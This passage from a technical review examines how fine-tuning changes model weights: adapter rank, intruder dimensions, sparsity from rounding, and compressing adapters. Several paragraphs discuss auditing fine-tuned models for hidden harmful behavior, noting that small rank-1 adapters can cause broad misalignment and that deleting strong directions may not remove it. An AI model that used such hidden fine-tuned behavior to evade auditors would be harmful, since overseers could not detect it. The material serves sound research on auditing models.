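On average, training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. For the math-specialized Qwen2.5 7B, training 196 parameters gave only 29% of the improvement, and training about 100,000 gave 80%.

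The untrained model's GSM8K score calls for some caution because it was 76% in the first experiment and 88.2% here, where Morris and colleagues took the scores for no training and full fine-tuning from another team's work. Differences in prompting or grading could explain this 12-point gap, which is almost as large as the 15-point gain attributed to the 13 numbers.

### Learned in training or already there

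An adapter's thirteen trained parameters cannot contain instructions for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and that training changes only its style, for example by making its answers longer. In their experiments, models with larger adapters tended to give longer answers and get higher rewards.

Differences between models support this explanation. Llama 3 models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen2.5 models to reach the same performance, and they hardly improved with fewer than five trained parameters. A newer Qwen model reached about 82% on GSM8K with one trained parameter, about five points above its starting score. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case the small adapter would mostly bring out what the model had already learned.

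A model can be tuned by trial and error when the adapter has only a few numbers. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries settings of the TinyLoRA numbers, counts how many problems the model solves with each, and uses the counts to choose what to try next. With four or fewer numbers, the search matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning across ten models, using about 30% of the computation.

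The starting model can matter more than the adapter. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, used reinforcement learning to train three models of about 8 billion weights on very hard math problems. The best LoRA adapter reached 79.3% on Qwen3 8B but only 2.7% on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.3% on Apertus 8B. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but a model that almost never solves a problem receives few rewards to learn from.

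Prior exposure to test problems probably isn't the whole explanation, because rank 1 also matched full fine-tuning on Llama. But a small adapter is evidence that the adjustment was small and doesn't measure the size of the ability itself. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning may need to train very few parameters to bring out a harmful behavior that a model can already produce, but many more to teach one that depends on new facts.

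### When a higher rank makes training fail

The main experiment of Kazakov and Javat varied the rank of the adapter on Qwen3 8B and kept the other training settings fixed:

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3%. A rank-256 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the collapse. Training must have failed to find a good update that the adapter could represent.

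The rank at which the collapse occurred depended on the batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. At a batch size of 64, rank 64 worked in both runs, which used different random seeds. At batch sizes of 128 and 256, rank 64 fell below 9% in both runs, although larger batches also meant fewer steps. Generating more attempts per problem did not prevent the collapse at rank 256.

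An earlier ICML 2026 abstract of *Structure Over Scale* attributed the failures to "degenerate solutions" that earn the reward without coherent reasoning. The later, fuller paper supports a more modest interpretation. With the largest batches, the failing adapters stayed near zero throughout training, which looks more like training never got started than like the adapters found a shortcut to the reward. The collapsed updates also weren't simply concentrated in fewer directions. When directions are weighted by strength, the failed rank-256 update used about 18, and the working rank-64 update used about 14.

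Kazakov and Javat therefore treat the collapse as a limit on stable training that depends on several settings together. They used one learning rate for all ranks and acknowledge that tuning it for each rank could move the limit. They also report that Thinking Machines, which did tune the rate, saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model.

The scaling constant could also contribute to the failure. Kazakov and Javat kept it at 32 for every rank. Biderman and colleagues had found that, in supervised training, a rank-256 adapter did much better with a constant of 512 than with 32 at every learning rate they tried. But Thinking Machines also used 32, so this setting alone is not enough to cause the failure.

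Higher ranks can do worse in supervised training too. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained RoBERTa models on three language tasks with ranks from 1 up to the full dimension, choosing the best learning rate for each setting. The stable rank of the updates grew much more slowly than the permitted rank, and accuracy declined above a certain rank, which depended on the task and model. An adapter's rank setting is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work or how many directions it will use.

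### Equal scores, different models

Two models that each answer 90% of a test correctly can disagree on 20% of the questions if they get different ones wrong. Equal test scores don't limit how much the models can differ on inputs outside the test.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for such differences in the weights. They computed the singular directions of each whole weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They called any of the ten strongest directions after fine-tuning an "intruder dimension" if even the most similar original direction was quite different from it.

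Models trained with LoRA had many intruders, which are strong new directions that the adapters added to the weights. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, and their training had mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing directions. In Llama-2 7B trained on mathematics, intruders appeared at LoRA ranks up to 256 but not at rank 2,048.

The difference affected behavior that the task score did not measure. RoBERTa models with equal task accuracy differed in how well they still predicted text from their pretraining data. In a set of LoRA runs at different learning rates, the number of intruders had a 0.97 correlation with the loss of this ability, but no significant correlation with task accuracy.

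To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2 model trained on math questions, reducing them to 30% of their strength lowered task accuracy by 0.1% and removed a third of the forgetting. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. At full strength, the intruders therefore harmed the model's other abilities much more than they helped the trained skill.

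On the whole, LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. When Biderman and colleagues trained on coding questions, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval but kept more of the model's commonsense ability. It also gave more varied answers to the same problem. But Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot more at high learning rates. When they trained a model on six tasks in a row, LoRA also forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, especially at low ranks.

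Averages over many tests can also hide differences. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) measured how training on one task or language affects performance on others. On average, the effects of LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by 0.04 percentage points, but they went in the same direction in only about 67% of individual cases. Some of this disagreement may be noise around very small effects. Both methods also used the same training settings, which may not have suited them equally.

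Standard LoRA also leaves some parts of a model unchanged. In a reinforcement learning experiment described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about one seventh as far as full fine-tuning and did not change the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. Full fine-tuning changed both, and *What Broke & Why* links this to a difference in the model's thinking mode, an ability outside the training task.

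When a low-rank adapter matches full fine-tuning, that is evidence that a low-rank change is enough to produce the behavior. This includes harmful behavior, since rank-1 adapters can cause broad misalignment. But an auditor cannot rely on training a small adapter to match a suspect model's scores and inspecting the adapter instead, because even if every score matches, the adapter could lack the model's hidden behavior or have side effects that the model doesn't.

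## The rank of the updates that training actually produces

A successful small adapter doesn't show what ordinary training produces, so researchers also measure the update from full fine-tuning, ΔW. Their descriptions of it seem to conflict, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Biderman and colleagues called it high rank, and Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) called it nearly full rank in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Other measurements of the same kind of update show a few directions far stronger than the rest.

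### Five ways to count directions

Let σ₁, σ₂, … be the strengths of an update's singular directions, from strongest to weakest. The energy of a direction is its squared strength, and pᵢ is direction i's share of the total energy. Altaf compares five measures, which differ in how much weight they give to the strongest directions.

Suppose a matrix has 100 directions. One holds 10% of the energy, and the other 99 share the rest equally.

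| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is a direction's share of the summed strengths | about 98 |
| 90% energy rank | Smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 89 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 55 |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 10 |

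Each of the 99 weaker directions holds about 0.91% of the energy. Strength is the square root of energy, so each is about 30% as strong as the strongest direction and easily passes the 1% threshold. The strongest direction and 88 others together hold 90% of the energy, because 10% + 88 × 0.91% = 90%. The participation ratio is 1 / (0.1² + 99 × 0.0091²), or 55. Stable rank depends only on the strongest direction's share of the energy, so it is 1 / 0.1 = 10.

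If all 100 directions were equally strong, the 90% energy rank would be 90 and the other four measures would be 100. With these uneven strengths, the highest of the five measures is ten times the lowest.

### Comparing an update with noise

Even a random matrix has somewhat uneven strengths, so a rank measure is hard to interpret without its noise baseline. Altaf fully fine-tuned two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, and averaged each measure over all their attention and MLP matrices. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initializations of the same model. For Qwen, supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 instructions with answers gave these results, as shares of the maximum rank:

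| Measure | Fine-tuning update | Noise | Update below noise by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% | 49% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% |

Altaf at first concluded that fine-tuning looked almost like noise, because the number of singular values above 1% of the largest differed by only 2% between the update and noise. That threshold is arbitrary, and raising it to 10% widens the gap to 18%. Stable rank, computed from the same singular values, is 4.5 times lower for the update than for noise.

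On average, the strongest direction of the update holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise. The strengths decline slowly after the first few directions, and this long tail holds most of the energy. An update can therefore be both high rank and concentrated. The long tail is why capturing 90% of the energy takes 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical adapter has, as Biderman and colleagues reported.

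Being more concentrated than noise is a weak test, however, because the original weights also pass it. Their stable rank is 17.8% of the maximum in Qwen and 14.0% in SmolLM2. The fine-tuning updates are more concentrated than the original weights on average, though not in every type of matrix.

### What the training data changes

An auditor could learn more from a concentrated update if it appeared only after certain kinds of training. To test whether it does, Altaf trained the same models on Wikipedia articles, on Python code, and on the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each shuffled, keeping the number of tokens and the optimizer settings fixed. Altaf also ran DPO twice from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, once on 10,000 preference pairs and once on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them.

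| Training | Stable rank, Qwen | Stable rank, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Python code | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Wikipedia with shuffled words | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| DPO, real preferences | 5.3% | not run |
| DPO, half the preferences swapped | 5.5% | not run |
| Noise | 43.6% | 35.4% |

In SmolLM2, the type of training data makes a real difference to the rank of the update, but instruction tuning falls within the range of ordinary text, between Wikipedia and code.

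Training on swapped preferences is a stricter control. The model trained on real preferences favored the better answer in 65% of about 190 new pairs, and a second run reached 74%. The model trained on swapped preferences scored 51%, which is chance, yet its update had nearly the same shape and size. Learning the preferences therefore contributed almost nothing to the shape of the DPO update.

Shuffled Wikipedia text gave the most concentrated update in both models. In SmolLM2, a single direction held 21% of the update's energy on average, although a model can learn little from such text beyond which words are common. Altaf tested whether the update mainly pushed the model toward frequent words, but the strongest directions of other updates did this too, so the result remains unexplained. An auditor who treated low stable rank as a warning sign would flag the model trained on shuffled text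 before one trained on instructions.

Altaf also compared the 16 strongest output directions of each update. The overlap between two updates is 1 if their sets of directions span the same space, and about 0.04 for random spaces in Qwen. Two Qwen runs overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32 when trained on the same kind of data, and by 0.20 to 0.22 when trained on different data. So the data affects the directions, but fine-tunes of one model overlap well above the random level even when their data differs. This fits Khilar's finding that two unrelated fine-tunes act most strongly on similar tokens.

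This overlap ignores sign, but sign matters for preferences because swapping a pair reverses the preference being trained. The real and swapped DPO updates overlapped by 0.27, almost the same as two real runs (0.28). Altaf then treated each update as one long list of numbers and computed the cosine between updates, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones. It was 0.084 between the two real runs and 0.040 between the first real run and the swapped one. The cosine does distinguish the swapped run from the second real run, but some of the similarity may come from training examples the runs shared.

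### Thirteen released models

Altaf's training runs were small, so Altaf also measured 13 pairs of released models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to see whether the pattern holds more widely. Seven pairs were base models and their instruction-following versions, three were the SFT, DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three involved models specialized in code or mathematics. The threshold count was 91–99% of the maximum in every pair, while stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise.

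The specialists did not follow a consistent pattern. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B had a more concentrated update than the instruction-following version of the same base model, but the two larger specialists had less concentrated updates. The released models differ in both data and amount of training, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

The OLMo 2 1B SFT model was trained from a separate checkpoint from late in pretraining, not from the main released version of the base model, as one would expect. The cosine between the weights of the SFT model and the main release was 0.00. Subtracting the main release still gave a plausible result, with a stable rank 4.4 times below noise, close to the value for the real update. An auditor therefore has to check that two models are related before interpreting the difference between them, and a rank measure cannot show whether they are.

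### Does an unchanged rank make post-training superficial?

Some researchers measure the rank of the whole weight matrix W instead of the update. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-following versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The entropy effective rank of the weights averaged about 85% of the maximum, and post-training hardly changed it. In one attention matrix of Qwen3 14B, for example, it was 935 both before and after. They took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches them which style or format to use.

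Altaf confirmed the measurement but disagreed with the interpretation. In Qwen3 0.6B, post-training changed the effective rank of the weights by only 0.13%. Altaf then added a random update of the same size to each matrix of the base model. This changed the effective rank by only 0.50% but reduced accuracy on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. Many of the damaged model's answers hit the length limit, but only 7–8% of its completed answers were correct, compared with 63% for the intact model.

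One of these random updates had the same singular values as the real one but random directions. It cut accuracy to 5.8%, while the real update produced a working assistant that scored 64.5% in its own chat format. Any measure that depends only on singular values, as all five rank measures do, is identical for these two updates and so can't distinguish the useful one from the harmful one.

The rank of W is especially insensitive to the update, ΔW, because ΔW is small compared with W. In the seven pairs of base and instruction-following models, ΔW was 1–13% of the size of W. Adding ΔW can shift each singular value of W by at most the largest singular value of ΔW, so the large singular values of W barely change.

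Other measurements of W require the same caution. *GRRR* (2026) examined 29 post-training steps and found that SFT and RL both left the singular values of the weights almost unchanged, even when the resulting models behaved differently. Earlier, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had reported in *The Path Not Taken* that SFT distorts these values and RL preserves them. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) studied the matrix that turns a model's final activations into token scores. The matrix's effective rank before fine-tuning did not reliably predict how well the model would learn new code or how much it would forget.

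This does not show that post-training is deep, only that the question needs a different test, such as one based on information. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how many bits long a program must be to get a given score from a model. Pretraining made high scores reachable, and post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach them. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little improvement. This supports a version of the hypothesis, although the post-training data included the training sets of both benchmarks, which could explain part of the effect.

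### Shrinking the update

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. Their method, Timber, rounds the effective rank of the update up to a whole number K, keeps the K strongest directions and weakens the rest. They aimed to move the model slightly back toward its base version so that its answers would be more varied but no less accurate. They reported average gains of 0.4 to 1.7 points across seven models.

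The effective rank of an update is close to that of noise, so the cutoff is high. In Qwen3 0.6B it keeps 83% of the directions, which hold 98.9% of the energy. Altaf compared this edit with two larger ones on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, generating eight answers per problem:

| Edit to the update | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 85.1% |
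| Timber, weaker directions multiplied by 0.2 | 62.3% | 85.3% |
| Stable rank as the cutoff, weaker directions halved | 62.9% | 86.9% |
| Whole update multiplied by about 0.75 | 65.8% | 87.8% |

The last two edits shrink the update by the same amount overall, so the advantage of uniform scaling does not come from making a bigger change. Choosing directions by rank gave no added benefit here, although Wu and colleagues argued that simple scaling often fails.

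The results differed on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Wu and colleagues had reported a 5.1-point improvement for this model, but Altaf found changes of less than one point from Timber, with an uncertainty of about three points either way. Uniform scaling reduced average accuracy by about three points, which could be chance, but raised the share of questions answered correctly at least once in four tries from 46.6% to 54.0%. Shrinking an update may therefore make answers more varied without making the model better. This is not an exact replication because Altaf used different prompts and a shorter answer limit, though doubling the limit made little difference.

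### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

Mukherjee and colleagues counted how many weights change during RL, counting preference methods such as DPO as RL. In ten released models, RL left 68.5–96.0% of the weights unchanged. SFT left only 6–15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed were spread over nearly all layers and matrices, and in the four models for which they reported rank, the updates had an average rank of 99.2–99.8% of the maximum.

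An update can be both sparse and full rank. If training changes only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it alters 0.02% of the entries, but the update still has rank 4,096 because each changed entry has a row and a column to itself. A rank-1 update, by contrast, can change every entry.

The changed weights also seem to be enough for training. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an RL run but trained only the weights that had changed in the first run. The new model scored 72.2% on a set of 500 math problems, compared with 69.8% for the model from the first run. Different runs tended to change the same weights. In two DPO runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

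"Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models" attributes the sparsity of RL's weight updates mainly to training on text the model already considers likely. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. The difference between RL and SFT may therefore depend more on the source of the text than on the training method.

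### How rounding distorts sparsity and rank

Part of the sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. Most released models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. Near 0.1, for example, neighboring values are about 0.0005 apart, so a weight has to move by roughly 0.00024 before its stored value changes. At a typical learning rate for RL, one training step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take about 80 steps in the same direction to change the stored value.

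*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that, in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. Training systems usually accumulate updates in a 32-bit copy of the weights, so repeated small changes can eventually change the bfloat16 values. RL also tends to use lower learning rates than SFT, which would make its updates look sparser even if both methods updated every weight. The paper cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

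Storing weights only in bfloat16 can erase small updates completely. In Altaf's first fine-tuning runs, 77–98% of the weights never changed for this reason. Altaf discarded those runs and kept 32-bit weights in the later ones, where nearly every weight changed.

The measured sparsity also depends on how unchanged weights are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighboring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so the count can miss real changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used a tolerance that scales with the weight on more recent models, and found that RL left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for SFT. When they raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found sparser updates from RL, and the sparsity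 declined as training continued.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. Five RL runs from one model, with different data and training methods, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed by either run in a pair were changed by both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the original model steers RL toward certain weights and that rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. However, rounding could also produce some of this overlap, because small weights need smaller changes to reach a new stored value and all five runs started with the same small weights.

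Rounding can also inflate rank. Suppose a developer adds an exactly rank-1 update to a model and stores the result in bfloat16. The rounding errors do not follow the rank-1 pattern, so the difference between the stored models will usually have a much higher rank, often the maximum.

To check for this, Altaf simulated the rounding in the released models and counted the update directions stronger than any that rounding alone could create. For most pairs, 91–100% of the directions were stronger. For OLMo's DPO and RL stages, only 13% and 3% were, although the threshold count was above 90% for both. These two stages left the stored values of 39% and 52% of the weights unchanged, respectively.

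"Nearly full rank" is therefore weak evidence about what RL does. Mukherjee and colleagues do not state the tolerance they used for rank, and a random matrix also scores 99.6% on Altaf's threshold count. Their result could hold even if only a few strong directions mattered among thousands of weak ones. However, Altaf's only RL example was the OLMo stage, whose update was too small to measure reliably above rounding, so it remains unclear how concentrated RL updates are.

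### Measured rank and the rank an adapter needs

The rank of a finished update might still help a developer choose an adapter's rank. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) tested this in *Behemoth*. They trained a 31-million-parameter transformer, small enough for many experiments, on artificial facts about 120,000 subjects with six attributes each. They then fine-tuned it to change one fact, make the same change to ten facts, make ten different changes, or forget an attribute by giving the same answer for every subject.

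When full fine-tuning changed one fact, fewer than 40 of a possible 256 directions held 95% of each matrix's update. The number was much higher for all three larger edits. For adapters, by contrast, rank 32 was enough for either one change or ten identical changes, while ten different changes needed rank 64.

Restricting full fine-tuning to fewer layers lowered the measured rank of the larger edits, in some cases by a factor of ten, and changing ten facts could still succeed. Yet rank-32 adapters generally had to cover several layers, while adapters of rank 64 or more did not. Iofinova and Alistarh conclude that the measured rank is not a useful guide to adapter rank, and that many updates of different ranks can produce similar edits. They tried no adapters below rank 32, so the minimum rank could be lower. The model and its facts are also much simpler than real ones.

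Similar training can also produce very different updates in larger models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) used rank-8 adapters and then trained the same matrices without a rank limit. The unrestricted updates had an average stable rank of about 47, whereas an adapter's stable rank cannot exceed 8. An adapter may also use far fewer directions than its rank permits, as in the RL experiments of Kazakov and Javat.

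Methods that train few numbers can produce high-rank updates and still work well. Gurung and Campbell (2025), in *HYPERADAPT*, multiply each row and each column of the original matrix by a trained number:

W' = AWB

Here A and B are diagonal matrices, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 trained numbers, as many as a rank-1 LoRA adapter. But the update, AWB − W, can have full rank because it reuses all the directions of W. On eight language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa-Large, this method averaged 86.9, rank-1 LoRA with the same number of trained parameters averaged 85.0, and full fine-tuning averaged 88.9.

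A higher-rank update also doesn't necessarily remove more from a model. In another experiment, Iofinova and Alistarh trained their model on facts in which two attributes always matched, then fine-tuned it to forget only the first. As the adapter rank rose, the model forgot the first attribute more reliably but retained more of the second. After full fine-tuning, it still gave the second attribute with almost perfect accuracy, so anyone who knew that the two matched could recover the first. Depending on the choice of layers, the model could also lose most of the second attribute or keep nearly all of it.

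## Which part of an update carries the behavior

Rank measures don't account for what an update does when the model runs, so they cannot show which parts of it matter. A more direct test is to remove or coarsen part of the update and measure how much of the behavior remains. David and colleagues use such a test to find the behavioral rate, the smallest compressed adapter that keeps 90% of the gain from fine-tuning.

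### How much of an adapter the behavior needs

To compress an adapter to one or more bits per value, the researchers round each value to one of a few levels, set separately for each row. To go below one bit, they first drop some of the adapter's rank-1 pieces. For example, if the loss is 1.0 for the base model, 0.6 with the original adapter and 0.64 with a compressed copy, the copy keeps 0.36 / 0.40, or 90%, of the original's reduction in loss.

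For an adapter that raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 61.5 points, several ways of compressing it gave these results:

| Compression | Bits per value | Relative weight error | Accuracy gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizes weight error, may drop rows | 0.98 | 0.54 | 3% |
| Minimizes weight error, keeps every row | 1.03 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Uniform rounding, 1 bit | 1.02 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Rounding that allows exact zeros | 0.63 | 0.88 | 61% |
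| Uniform rounding, 2 bits | 1.97 | 0.31 | 99% |

The first method saved space by dropping rows whose removal added little to the weight error, but the behavior depended on those rows. The fourth method produced a smaller file with a much larger weight error, yet it kept about 20 times as much of the gain as the first.

### Why equal errors have unequal effects

If *e* is the error that compression adds to the weights, the resulting increase in loss is approximately

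½ eᵀHe

where H, the curvature matrix, describes how sharply the loss bends in each direction around the trained adapter. Suppose the curvature is 100 along one direction and 1 along another. An error of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss in the first direction but only 0.005 in the second. Weight error would rank compressed copies correctly only if the curvature were the same in every direction that compression disturbs.

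The formula assumes small errors and an adapter that is already near the best point for the behavior in question. Below one bit per value, its predictions had the wrong size and even the wrong sign. The formula explains why errors of the same size can do different amounts of damage, but it can't replace testing the compressed model.

The location of an error also matters. At the same total file size, reducing precision in the last third of the layers consistently did the most damage. The updates were about equally large throughout the model, but they shifted the activations more in later layers. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) reports an even larger difference for forgetting, with some layers accounting for up to 240 times more of it than others in interventions of matched size.

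### The same data in different base models

David and colleagues trained adapters on the same three datasets in seven base models. Financial tagging, which assigns standard labels to items in company reports, had the lowest behavioral rate in six of them. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, where math had a lower rate. Keeping 90% of the math gain took 0.41 bits per value in that model but 1.03 in Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a related model specialized for mathematics. Compressibility therefore doesn't depend only on the dataset.

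The amount of information in the data does not reliably predict the rate either. Within one model and one dataset, increasing the number of distinct examples raised the rate. But when the researchers taught models 128 arbitrary label assignments generated from 4 to 512 random bits, the rate did not simply follow the number of bits.

Once an adapter exists, a better guide is how far one can shrink it. Let α₉₀ be the smallest factor by which one can multiply the whole update and still keep 90% of its gain. One-bit rounding also weakens the update, to a fraction γ of its original strength. Keeping a share *p* of the rank-1 pieces at one bit each costs about *p* bits per value and acts roughly like multiplying the update by *p*γ. Setting *p*γ equal to α₉₀ gives

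behavioral rate ≈ α₉₀ / γ

If 30% of the update's strength is enough and one-bit rounding leaves 60%, the rule gives an estimate of 0.5 bits per value. Its typical error was 0.068 bits per value on 42 adapters from five base models. The researchers devised the rule after measuring the rates for these adapters, so it still needs to be tested on new measurements.

### A damaged adapter that improves when compressed

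Measuring a behavioral rate assumes that everything fine-tuning added is worth keeping. David and colleagues tested what compression does when part of the update is harmful. They trained models on math questions with correct final answers but worked solutions from other questions. Qwen2.5 7B scored 77.6% on GSM8K before this training and 23.7% after. The researchers then dropped half of the adapter's rank-1 pieces and stored the rest at one bit per value. With this compressed adapter, the model scored 82.9%, close to the 83.2% it reached after training on intact solutions.

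The compressed adapter also kept 97% of the base model's accuracy on a group of harder math tests, while the adapter from intact solutions kept 44%. Part of this gap probably comes from answer format. The adapter from intact solutions scored 1% on a four-choice high school test, where guessing would give 25%. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, which has no answer choices. The compressed adapter scored 59.0% there, the adapter from intact solutions 49.5%, and the base model 58.5%.

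To find which directions caused the damage, the researchers split the rank-16 update into its singular directions and tested every range of consecutive directions by itself. The strongest directions lowered accuracy, a middle range raised it, and the weakest had little effect. The boundaries between these ranges differed between models.

This might suggest that compression works by filtering out a few bad directions. The controls on Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over three training runs, don't fit that explanation well:

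| Version of the damaged update | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| No update (base model) | 77.6% |
| Complete update | 23.8% |
| Strongest direction deleted | 30.9% |
| Only the strongest direction | 42.8% |
| Only the strongest direction, at 1 bit | 83.2% |
| Random rank-1 projection of the update | 80.1% |
| All directions, at 1 bit | 65.1% |
| Whole update scaled to the size of its strongest direction | 23.9% |

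Deleting the strongest direction repaired little, so the other 15 must also do harm. Storing the strongest direction at one bit instead gave the best score in the table. Multiplying it by a suitable factor below 1 recovered most of the same accuracy, so the direction was useful at low strength even though it was harmful at full strength.

A simple approximation shows how this can happen. If one multiplies an update A by α, performance changes by about

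α·gᵀA − ½α²·AᵀHA

where *g* is the gradient of performance at the base model and H is now the curvature of performance there, with its sign reversed. The first term is the initial benefit and the second is the cost of going too far. If performance peaks at α = 0.3, every factor up to 0.6 beats the base model, but the full update loses about four times as much as the best factor gains.

Shrinkage doesn't explain everything. At equal size, one-bit storage kept a small advantage over simple scaling. Scaling the whole update down to the size of its strongest direction also failed, but this test would have shrunk the update very little if that direction holds most of the update's size. Training rank also mattered. After compression to one direction at one bit, adapters trained at rank 1 reached only about 60%, while those trained at ranks 2 to 16 reached 78–81%.

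One-bit storage is not a general repair either. When all directions were kept, it raised the damaged Mistral 7B adapter's score only from 15.7% to 24.2%, and it lowered a healthy adapter's score from 68.9% to 59.3%. The damage in these experiments was deliberate, so accidental faults could have a different structure. Still, ordinary adapters may also have badly set strengths. *Spectral Surgery* (2026) found that their directions were fairly stable and suited to the task, while their strengths could be inefficient or harmful. Even random changes to the strengths occasionally improved an adapter.

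### Choosing which numbers to train

Compression tests which parts of a finished update matter. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) instead chose which parts to update before training. They froze the random matrix A of a LoRA adapter, set B to zero, and trained only a small subset of B's entries. They picked the subset either at random or by running about 50 examples through the model and keeping the entries with the strongest gradients. They scored gradient strength in two ways, averaging either each entry's gradient, which favors entries whose gradients have the same sign across examples, or its squared gradient, which ignores sign.

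| Training and test | Before | Random entries | Chosen entries (better rule) | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-VL 7B on visual math | 62.5% | 66.4% | 67.8% | 66.9% |
| RL, Qwen2.5 7B on MATH-500 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 76.0% | 74.6% |
| RL, Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| RL, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on MATH-500 | 43.6% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

In reinforcement learning on the Qwen base models, randomly selected entries produced almost no improvement, while an equal number of deliberately chosen entries matched the full adapter. For the 1.5B model, this was 10,000 of about 20 million entries. The size of that model's improvement is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives a different starting score, 44.5%, but this doesn't affect the 7B result. Random entries did much better in the instruction-tuned Llama model.

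The evidence that placement matters less in supervised training is weaker. On most of the supervised language tests, even full LoRA gained less than two points, so placement could make little difference. The visual math result is more informative because full LoRA gained 4.4 points there and random entries gained 3.9.

Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the contrast to how gradients add up across steps. In supervised training of Qwen2.5 7B on math, gradients at different steps had an average cosine of 0.85, so nearly every entry kept moving in the same direction. In reinforcement learning, the cosine was about zero. Over 1,000 equal steps, an entry that always moves in one direction travels 1,000 step lengths, while one that moves back and forth at random typically ends up about 32 step lengths from where it started. In reinforcement learning, only entries with consistent gradients change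 much, and a random subset contains few of them. Raising the adapter's scaling constant by a factor of 128 did not help the random subsets.

This seems to conflict with the result of Morris and colleagues, who trained just 13 numbers and also used random matrices. But each number changed many weights at once, along strong directions of the original model, which had already been instruction-tuned. The count of trained numbers therefore means little unless we know what each one controls.

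The size of a weight change also did not determine its effect in the experiment. Random subsets of entries moved about as far as chosen ones but hardly changed the model's predictions. In the Qwen base models, 70–98% of the entries chosen by average gradient were in the first five layers, but the effect on predictions was largest in late layers. Only about half of the selection stayed the same when the researchers added noise as large as A, so the chosen entries are not fixed sites of a skill.

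### Deleting strong directions to remove a behavior

A direction's strength in an update doesn't reliably indicate how much it contributes to a particular behavior, so an auditor who deletes the strongest directions may not remove the unwanted behavior. In the damaged math adapter, deleting the top direction recovered only 7 of the 54 lost points. The intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened were also strong, but they contributed far more to forgetting than to the trained skill.

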